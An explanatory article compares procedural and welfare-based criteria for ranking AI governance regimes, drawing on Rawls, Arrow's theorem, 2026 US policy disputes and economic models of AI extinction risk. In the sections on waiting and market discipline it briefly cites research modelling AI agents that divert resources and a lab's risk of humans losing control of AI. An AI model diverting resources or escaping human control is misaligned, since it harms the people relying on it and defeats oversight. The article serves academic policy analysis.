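# Procedural and welfare-based criteria for comparing AI governance arrangements

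## What is compared, and by which kinds of criterion

Procedural and welfare-based criteria are two kinds of standard for ranking ways of governing artificial intelligence. A welfare-based criterion ranks arrangements by their effect on how well lives go. A procedural criterion ranks them by how people make, check and revise decisions, without first ranking the results. The two often give the same ranking, but the choice between them starts to matter when the people choosing an arrangement cannot agree on which results would be good or which to expect.

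The criteria rank governance arrangements, meaning the whole set of rules, bodies and practices that decides how companies build some class of AI systems, how people use it and who supervises them. The definition includes practices because a ranking based only on written rules can misjudge how an arrangement works. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two new models from the AI company Anthropic. The standoff lasted nearly three weeks and took both models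 offline for users worldwide, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued in *What Should Be Done*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing regime in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

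Judging only whether the June block was right tells us little about how the arrangement will handle the next model. The block may have been right even if the practice behind it was bad, and a good arrangement will sometimes produce a wrong decision. People also have to choose an arrangement before they know which models it will have to deal with. The philosopher John Rawls (1999) made a similar point about the distribution of wealth in *A Theory of Justice*, where he argued that it is a mistake to require every transaction, viewed in isolation, to be just, and that we should judge the system of institutions instead. His point applies only partly to AI. One release could do enough harm to outweigh a long run of good decisions, so single decisions still need judging.

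### Licensing, disclosure and self-governance

Three simplified arrangements for the most capable AI models make the comparison concrete.

Under **licensing (L)**, a developer needs a public agency's approval before releasing a model. The agency sets the tests and can refuse or withdraw approval. Geoffrey Hinton wants such a system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator (Shibu 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the comparison with aircraft. He argued in June that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The newest proposal close to L is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated December 4, 2026, which would require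 independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

Under **disclosure (D)**, a developer can release an AI system without anyone's permission, but it must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and let independent auditors check whether it keeps to the plan. It faces penalties for concealment and for broken commitments. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal bill of June 2026 that comes close to this, with published plans and an audit every six months.

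Under **self-governance (S)**, each company writes its own safety rules, decides whether a model meets them, and changes them when it sees fit. Companies may also make joint commitments. Six AI and chip companies made a voluntary, nonbinding one at the White House on September 29, 2026. The opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, in Common Dreams, treats that commitment as close to no regulation.

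| | Who decides on release | If nobody acts | What outsiders see | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | The agency | The model stays unreleased | What the agency publishes | The legislature and the agency |
| D | The developer | The model can go out | Safety plans, incident reports, audit findings | The legislature; developers revise their own plans in public |
| S | The developer | The model can go out | What the company chooses to show | The company |

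Real proposals mix these. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill as mostly disclosure and outside review, with a narrow power for the Commerce Department to block a model, but only by persuading a federal judge. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would move from one form to another. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, and later a model would have to pass the body's tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. An argument for or against L therefore bears on only one component of such a plan.

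### What each kind of criterion asks

The June restrictions show how different the two kinds of question are. An evaluator is anyone who ranks arrangements by their own values and beliefs. An evaluator with a welfare-based criterion would weigh the harm attackers could have done through the flaw that a "trusted partner" had found in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models, against the losses of the users who went without it and the time that, according to critics, the shutdown gave Chinese developers. Estimating each of these quantities requires guessing what would have happened if the government had acted differently.

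An evaluator using procedural criteria would look at three capacities of the arrangement. Detection is the capacity to reveal mistakes and harms, and here someone outside the company did find a flaw. Contestability is the capacity of affected people to bring a challenge to someone who can change the decision. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and negotiated with the administration, but if Ball is right, it had no stated requirements to argue from. Correction is the capacity to stop, reverse or repair what turns out to be wrong. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, but, as NDTV Profit noted, neither side explained which technical changes had led to the reversal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic repaired a dangerous model or the government withdrew a mistaken order.

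Procedural criteria are easier to apply here, because evaluators can usually find the relevant information on record or see that it is missing, but these criteria still involve value judgments. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on how the two kinds of criterion work in AI governance, gives the example of an automated system that fines every speeding driver alike. Because the system is impartial, it shows no leniency to someone rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. Likewise, an evaluator who ranks arrangements by how well they correct mistakes has already decided that correction is worth some delay and expense.

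### Deep disagreement

Some disputes about AI governance can be settled by producing the relevant document, but others are what *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 1985) calls deep. Ordinary argument, according to Fogelin, relies on many shared beliefs and preferences and on shared ways of settling disputes. Two people who disagree about which baseball player hit more triples last year, for example, can look it up. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between the underlying principles themselves. A disagreement can be heated without being deep, and it can go unresolved simply because one party is stubborn. In a deep disagreement, both parties can be unbiased, consistent and rigorous and still disagree. In Fogelin's example, opponents on abortion can agree on when the heartbeat begins, when a fetus becomes viable and even the sanctity of human life, yet disagree about the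 moral status of the fetus.

Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure could resolve such cases, and philosophers have argued about that conclusion ever since. People choosing an AI governance arrangement do not need to settle that argument, because they have a deadline. For their purposes, a deep disagreement is one about values, facts or whose interests count that nobody can expect argument and evidence to settle before the deadline. This definition is broader than Fogelin's because it includes factual questions that research may well answer in twenty years, but not before a legislature has to vote.

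Two people could agree on the odds of an AI disaster and still weigh innovation against safety differently because they hold different values. The opening section of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. The Common Dreams piece argues that only control in advance is adequate, because nobody can pay for a catastrophe after the fact.

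The odds of an AI catastrophe are disputed, and there is no record of earlier cases from which to estimate them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and that Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

People also disagree about whose interests count. When Anthropic complied with the June restrictions, it suspended access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. An evaluator who counts only Americans' interests will ignore the losses of users abroad, while one who counts everyone's may find that those losses matter most. The same question arises about AI systems. Two evaluators could agree on every measurement of a model's behaviour and still disagree about whether shutting it down could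 wrong it, much as the two sides in Fogelin's abortion example agree on the biology but disagree about the moral status of the fetus.

A ranking alone does not show which of these disagreements underlies it. Someone who ranks S above L may value innovation highly, doubt the danger, or care little about the people most exposed to it. Of these, only doubt about the danger is likely to change with better evidence.

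### A cake, a trial and a bet

An evaluator can judge a procedure by its results only if there is a standard for those results that is independent of the procedure. Rawls used three examples to distinguish the possible cases.

In what Rawls called perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard of the right outcome and a procedure sure to produce it. Dividing a cake is an example. If equal shares are fair, one person can cut the cake and take the last piece, and he will cut equally because he wants as much as possible. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. There is again an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence guarantee that result. In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution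 of money is fair, whatever it is. The bets must be voluntary, nobody may cheat, and each bet must have an expected gain of zero. People must also actually make the bets, because almost any distribution could have come about through fair gambling, and that doesn't make it fair.

Rawls's classification has critics. John Morss argues that pure procedural justice describes what we want from criminal courts better than Rawls's own label does, and Glen Newey (2012) concludes that none of the three categories gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice. The classification is still useful for asking what sort of problem the choice of an AI regime is.

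No test or audit guarantees that only safe models are released, so an AI governance arrangement is unlike Rawls's cake example, in which the procedure guarantees a fair division. For an evaluator with a welfare-based criterion, it is like his example of a criminal trial. Rawls said utilitarians see institutions this way, as more or less imperfect means to a goal already fixed, which for them is the greatest total satisfaction. An agency under L can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one, just as a court can free the guilty or convict the innocent, and the better regime is the one whose errors do less harm.

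Evaluators who deeply disagree about AI use different standards, whereas everyone in a courtroom agrees on what a correct verdict would be. When Rawls discussed the choice of a constitution, he assumed that people had already agreed on principles of justice, and he conceded that without such a standard the problem is "not well posed".

The choice does not meet the conditions for a fair bet, though one response is to treat it as a bet and accept whatever a fair procedure yields. Most of the people whom a released model might harm never agreed to bet, and few would call a mass-casualty attack acceptable just because the agency had followed its rules.

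Rawls's intermediate case, quasi-pure procedural justice, seems to fit best. Where principles leave several policies open, a policy is just if it lies within the permitted range and a legislature acting under a just constitution has enacted it. Some results of an AI regime fall outside almost anyone's permitted range. The June draft in Congress and Anthropic's draft bill propose different powers, but both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. For harms on that scale, it makes sense to judge an arrangement as one would a trial, by how often it fails to prevent them. Many other results, such as how fast products arrive and who profits, seem to fall within the permitted range, where a fair decision settles which policy is just. However, two American drafts are weak evidence that everyone shares a standard, and people who agree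 that a catastrophe would be a failure can still disagree about which arrangement makes one likely.

### Better, binding and accepted

An evaluator may value a procedure for its results or for its own sake. Instrumentalism is the view that institutions are justified only by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives as an example the economist Amartya Sen's argument that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there have reason to respond to the needs of the poor. Proceduralism is the view that some ways of deciding have value or authority that does not come from their results. This dispute is separate from the choice of criteria. A thorough instrumentalist may still rank arrangements by how well they detect and correct mistakes, because she cannot forecast their effects on welfare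 and thinks that arrangements which find their mistakes will do better in the long run.

Whichever view they take, someone who says an arrangement is better than its rivals is claiming that it is justified. Whether it also has authority, meaning a right to be obeyed, is a separate question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can hold that the balance of reasons favours democracy and deny that anyone has a duty to obey democratic decisions. Similarly, one can think licensing is the best arrangement and deny that a particular agency has the right to run it. Much of the argument in 2026 was about authority. TechCentral quotes the judgment that the heads of the leading AI companies agreed that Washington should regulate them, "differing mainly on who holds the authority". Amodei wanted a federal agency with statutory powers, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under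 government oversight. The question also arose between the federal and state governments, because the June draft in Congress would have barred the states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. A state legislator could therefore like the draft's safety rules and still oppose it.

Philosophers disagree about where authority comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) discusses both John Locke, who grounded it in consent, and Joseph Raz. For Raz, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. On this test, an agency whose staff spot dangers that developers miss has a claim to be obeyed. The agency Ball described would have trouble passing, because it has too few technical experts and no standard to apply. Although Raz's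 test ties authority closely to performance, a parliament with every right to decide can still choose a bad arrangement, and Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

Whether people accept an arrangement is a question of fact. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean people's belief that they ought to obey the regime they live under. A survey could measure that belief, but a high score would not show that the arrangement was good or had a right to rule. Obedience is even weaker evidence, since people may obey a decision they disagree with. Anthropic thought the government had overstated the flaw in Fable 5 but still shut off access. OpenAI limited the release of its next models at the government's request, while warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

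## Judging an arrangement by the welfare it produces

An evaluator who ranks arrangements by welfare works through five steps. She lists the outcomes that could follow: a safe model reaches the public on time, say, or an agency holds a safe model back, or a dangerous model gets out. She gives each outcome a probability under the arrangement, because licensing may make a dangerous release less likely than self-governance would, and a needless delay more likely. She measures how well each person's life goes in each outcome. She then combines those measures into one number per outcome with a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of all individuals into one ranking of outcomes. Finally she takes the expectation: she multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. For an arrangement *a*, the formula is

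V(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × W(u₁(s), …, uₙ(s))

where p(s | a) is the probability of outcome s under the arrangement, uᵢ(s) is the welfare of person i in that outcome, and W is the social welfare function. The best arrangement is the one with the highest V. An arrangement enters the formula only through the probabilities. Two arrangements that make the same outcomes equally likely therefore score the same however they reach their decisions, unless fair treatment is itself part of how well someone's life goes.

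### Sum, weighted sum and minimum

The utilitarian function, W = u₁ + … + uₙ, adds up everyone's welfare. The prioritarian function is W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g rises more and more slowly, as a square root does, so that a gain adds more to W when it goes to someone worse off. The maximin function, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ), depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person.

Suppose that three policies affect two equally large groups, people who gain from AI products and people who lose work to them.

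| Policy | Welfare of gainers and losers | Sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 25 and 1 | **26** | 6 | 1 |
| Light rules with compensation | 16 and 9 | 25 | **7** | 9 |
| Strict rules | 10 and 10 | 20 | 6.3 | **10** |

Each function ranks a different policy first, even when everyone accepts the numbers in the table. Maximin would still rank strict rules first if compensation left the losers at 9 and raised the gainers to a million, which is the usual reason for rejecting maximin. The utilitarian sum has the opposite problem, because it ranks light rules first by one point even though they leave half the population at 1. All of these functions also require welfare to be comparable between people, which is hard to establish.

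Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which is easy to confuse with the fact that money does more for the poor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would probably benefit more from it than a rich one, and a utilitarian already takes that into account. But suppose the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give the bill to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

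For a prioritarian, it also matters whether the adjustment for inequality applies to expected or final welfare. If a coin toss decides which of two groups gets 25 and which gets 1, each group expects 13. The square roots of the final amounts add up to 6, while a certain 10 for each group gives 6.3, so the certain option is better. The square roots of the expected amounts add up to 7.2, which makes the toss better. The formula above uses final welfare. Someone who thinks a risk is acceptable if everybody shares it equally may prefer to use expected welfare.

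### What the numbers measure

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some say it is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Others say it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Still others say a life goes well if it contains certain objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Amartya Sen's capability approach focuses on what people are really able to do and be.

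Suppose someone spends every evening with an AI companion and has let her friendships lapse. If she enjoys this and wants nothing else, she is doing well by the standards of pleasure and preference. If friendship is an objective good, she has lost something that matters to her welfare even if she doesn't miss it. Whether she has lost a capability depends on whether she could still make friends if she chose to. An arrangement that restricts such products could therefore raise or lower her welfare, depending on the account of welfare used.

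AI makes the preference account harder to use, because a system can shape the wants that it then satisfies. For this reason, Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare. Ruan would instead measure an institution by its contribution to people's lasting capabilities, with critical thresholds where gains elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall. A simple sum cannot represent this view, because in a sum, enough entertainment can always make up for a loss of health or freedom.

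In practice, governments usually rely on cost-benefit analysis rather than measuring welfare under any of these accounts. It puts gains and losses into money, usually according to what people would pay to get or avoid them, which makes it closest to the preference account. Even a risk of death can be valued this way. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need unless the analyst corrects for income. Prices can also miss most of a benefit because, as Ruan points out, a digital good can be immensely useful and cost almost nothing.

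### A fast regime and a slow one

Evaluators who agree to measure welfare by consumption can still reach opposite verdicts from the same forecast. For example, a fast regime for AI might give everyone a 95% chance of consumption 10 and a 5% chance of consumption 0.1, while a slow regime gives everyone 3 for certain. Everyone fares alike under each regime, so distribution doesn't affect the comparison. The verdict then depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption diminishes.

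With logarithmic utility, the fast regime scores higher, at 0.95 × ln 10 + 0.05 × ln 0.1, or about 2.07, against ln 3, or about 1.10, for the slow one. With utility of −1/c, where c is consumption, the slow regime scores higher, at about −0.33, against 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × (−10), or about −0.60, for the fast one.

This is because the two functions treat the bad outcome differently. On the logarithmic scale, a fall in consumption from 1 to 0.1 lowers welfare by as much as a rise from 1 to 10 increases it. On the −1/c scale, the same fall lowers welfare by 9 units, while no rise from 1, however large, can increase it by more than 1 unit. An evaluator using the logarithmic scale would therefore give up the fast regime's gamble only for guaranteed consumption of about 7.9 or more, while one using the −1/c scale would accept about 1.7.

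Better evidence could lead the two evaluators to agree, but only if it changed the estimated chance of disaster a lot. The evaluator with logarithmic utility accepts the fast regime until that chance passes about 26%, while the other accepts it only below about 2.4%. Between those figures, they disagree about the regime even if they agree on the odds. We can learn something about the curvature of utility from people's choices under risk, but how much risk one may impose on others is partly a moral question.

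### Growth against extinction

At a consumption of 0.1, people are in dire poverty but still alive. To include extinction, an analyst has to put a value on being alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero and chooses the utility of living so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly the current American ratio ($250,000 to $40,000).

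In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and each year carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain exceeds 1% of the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop running the AI when that value reaches 10. The value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. The curvature of the utility function determines how fast it rises.

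With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. This value reaches 10, the point at which it is best to stop, when c is about 55. That takes 40 years of growth, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If utility instead has the curvature of −1/c, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping value falls to 5. Today's value is already 6, so the best policy under either function is not to start.

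Jones's second model replaces the annual danger with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that a utilitarian planner would accept in exchange for various benefits from AI. The curvature number is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility and a value of 2 to utility of −1/c, where c is consumption.

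| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the curvature of utility is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling and we are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify much more risk because, as Jones puts it, they are in the same units as extinction, so the ceiling on utility from consumption does not apply to them. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer may therefore accept a risk several times greater than someone with the same values who expects it only to make people rich.

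Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which spending can remove, and values a life at $10 million. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Halving the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that reducing the risk of AI doom is worth paying for even if the risk is low. Jones's results suggest that this also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk.

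### The value of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that a planner can justify caution without the strongly curved utility function that justifies it in Jones. Their planner is risk-neutral and cares only about expected output minus damages. She goes slowly because some mistakes are irreversible and waiting brings information.

In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will be disastrous. If it is, half of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what they produce with it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. The model assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the probability falls from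 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. The planner adopts the technology first where it can do the least damage and extends it as she becomes more confident that it is safe.

With a discount rate of 4%, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a delay now gives up only a small share of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds adoption. The model also assumes that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, as they often do with software, there is much less reason to wait long.

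In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model of investment. A planner sees less benefit in extra AI capacity than private investors do, because when all firms expand together, changes in wages and in shared risk encourage AI agents to divert more resources. Both results count against self-governance, but neither automatically favours a general licence. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies are taxes that differ by sector, or a ban confined to the most dangerous sectors until the technology has proved fairly safe.

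Waiting also helps if researchers use the time to make AI safer, though nobody knows how productive that research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. The scenario uses a forecasting group's estimate that development at full speed carries a 75% risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes its original pace of development, the risk can fall to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity at which the plan still meets its commitments. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. Evaluators with different social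 welfare functions would disagree about that conversion, so leaving it out lets more of them use the result.

### Whose lives, and how far ahead

Bostrom's paper shows that a welfare comparison depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. He counts only people who already exist and sets aside future generations and digital minds. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

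Suppose the initial risk of a launch is 50%, and each year of safety work cuts it by 1% of its current value. Without discounting, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model, because people would die of ordinary causes faster than the launch got safer. With a 3% annual discount rate, the best delay is 29 years, because the discounted centuries of extra life are worth less than the decades that a failed launch would take away. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is again zero. Giving priority to the worse off also tends to shorten delays, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

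Counting the welfare of future people changes the result. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and all possible future generations count. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) had already said in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that an actor's values determine how much weight to put on reaching the benefits eventually, rather than soon enough for people now alive. In Jones's 2025 model, counting one future generation the size of the present one nearly doubles the best level of safety spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

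Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate in his 2023 model, with a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption as the payoff, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the benefits of longer lives added up over a far longer future.

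Part of the discount rate can come from the risk of extinction itself. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a rate for social welfare equal to the individual death rate plus the risk of extinction, minus the birth rate. It argues that people who think extinction is likely expect less future to protect, and so have less reason to pay to protect it. Other parts of the rate are a moral choice. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the average recommendation of economists in a survey as its benchmark, and tries the philosophers' average as one of the alternatives.

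Critics of Bostrom object mainly that his analysis leaves some people out and that life-years don't capture everything people value. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Another objection was that a view limited to existing people should not guide a society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about living people abroad. This is true of many governments, but it does not justify the practice. Bostrom says that his models do not on their own imply any particular policy.

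The welfare of AI systems may also belong in the sum. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a parameter, λ, to value the resources that AI agents use up without producing anything of value to humans. The paper counts that consumption as pure loss at λ = 0, where a large amount of it is a catastrophe, and as the legitimate welfare of humanity's successor at λ = 1. The same future can therefore rank among the worst or the best depending on λ, and we could not determine which setting is right by measuring the economy. If AI systems became numerous enough, their welfare could outweigh everything else in a utilitarian sum even if each system had only a small positive weight.

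### Guesses, stated and unstated

The main argument for putting up with these difficulties is that institutions exist to make lives go better. People set up a licensing agency to prevent harm, not for its own sake. Suppose everyone's life would go better under disclosure than under licensing, on every account of welfare, even after counting how much people mind being treated unfairly. Anyone who still preferred licensing would need a reason that benefits nobody, and would have to justify it to the people whose lives it made worse. In most real choices, some people gain and others lose, and the argument then supports judging by welfare but doesn't settle which social welfare function to use.

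Critics usually object that the inputs are guesses. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but with logarithmic utility, the optimal choice is to run AI for 40 years at 1% and never to start at 2%. The weakest guess may be p(s | a), the effect of the arrangement itself. Most of these models score speeds of development and largely leave out whether a real agency could achieve the speed it aimed for. Gan's ceiling on risk requires outside assessors who can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work underground or into the military.

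Defenders reply that every choice implies some guess. A legislator who refuses to estimate anything but votes for the slow regime in the example above still acts as though disaster is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify giving up the gains. If she has logarithmic utility, her vote makes sense only if she puts the chance of disaster above 26%. Stating that estimate lets other people challenge it, even though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

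The reply works against anyone who hopes to avoid guessing by not calculating, but it does not show that a calculation from bad guesses beats a simpler rule, such as preferring whichever arrangement is easier to reverse. Analysts can test a range of inputs, as Jones did when he found that spending at least 1% of GDP on safety was right in 65% of his runs. But someone has to choose the range. When Jones raised the upper limit on extinction risk from 2% to 10%, average optimal spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. An evaluator who starts from the 75% in Gan's scenario would reject both ranges as far too low.

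## Combining rankings from people who disagree

A welfare calculation gives one evaluator's ranking, but a legislature has many members and must reach one decision. Suppose three people rank licensing (L), disclosure (D) and self-governance (S). A safety campaigner ranks them L, D, S, because she wants an agency that can stop a release. A civil libertarian ranks them D, S, L, because he wants the public to see what companies are doing but fears a state licence more than a careless company. A start-up founder ranks them S, L, D. She prefers no rules, but if there must be some, she would rather settle the matter in advance with a licence than face years of audits and penalties.

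If the three vote on each pair, L beats D with the votes of the campaigner and the founder, D beats S with those of the campaigner and the libertarian, and S beats L with those of the libertarian and the founder. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever arrangement the three adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

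A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of votes. If the three start with L against D, L wins and then loses to S. If they start with D against S, the final winner is L, and if they start with S against L, it is D. A single vote between two options cannot cycle, but whoever picks the two options has much the same power.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He looked for a rule that takes everyone's rankings and returns one ranking for the group, and he set conditions that such a rule should meet. In their modern form there are five:

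- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people could have. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
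- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails on social ordering, as the cycle shows.

The proof starts from the whole group, which the Pareto condition guarantees will get its way, and shows that ever smaller groups must get their way too. The cycle illustrates the step from two people to one. Suppose the campaigner and the libertarian get their way whenever they agree. Both prefer D to S, so the group does too. If the group also ranks L above S, the campaigner has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer S to L. If it doesn't, the group ranks S at least as high as L, and since it ranks D above S, it must rank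 D above L. The libertarian has then prevailed alone, because the other two prefer L to D. Either way, one person has overruled everyone else on one pair, and by independence that person prevails on it whenever each person ranks those two options as they do here, wherever they rank the third.

A person who can decide one pair alone can then decide every pair. Suppose the campaigner can put L above S on her own. She ranks the options D, L, S, while the other two put L last and may order D and S either way. The group ranks D above L because everyone does, and L above S because she does. It must therefore rank D above S, even if both of the others prefer S. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

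Of the five conditions, independence has caused the most argument. Borda counting, which gives each option points for its place on each person's list, never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose a fourth option is a moratorium, M, and a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. One voter ranks the options L, D, S, M and two others rank them D, L, S, M. D wins by 11 points to 10. If the voter who favours L now moves D to the bottom of her list, below two options that everyone likes less, D drops to 9 points and L wins, although no voter has changed her order of L and D. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. But independence also throws away relevant information, since where people place L and D among the other options may indicate how much they care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy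 says it is surprising how little anyone has written to justify the condition.

Weakening the social ordering condition is of limited help. Allan Gibbard studied rules under which the group's strict preferences must be consistent, but its indifferences need not be. If the other conditions stay, a fixed set of people decides the ranking when they all agree, and each of them can veto any preference she opposes. The theorem can also be a problem for a single evaluator combining several procedural scores into one ranking, because the criteria then take the place of the voters.

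### Fewer rankings, or more than rankings

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always gives an ordering if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as from strict to loose, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their own favourite. The winner is then the median voter's favourite. If L, D and S lie in that order from strict to loose, someone who favours L or S would put D second, so nobody would rank D last.

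The founder, however, puts D last. Reordering the options along the line doesn't help, because whichever of L, D and S goes in the middle, someone ranks it last. Morreau (2014) suggests checking this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

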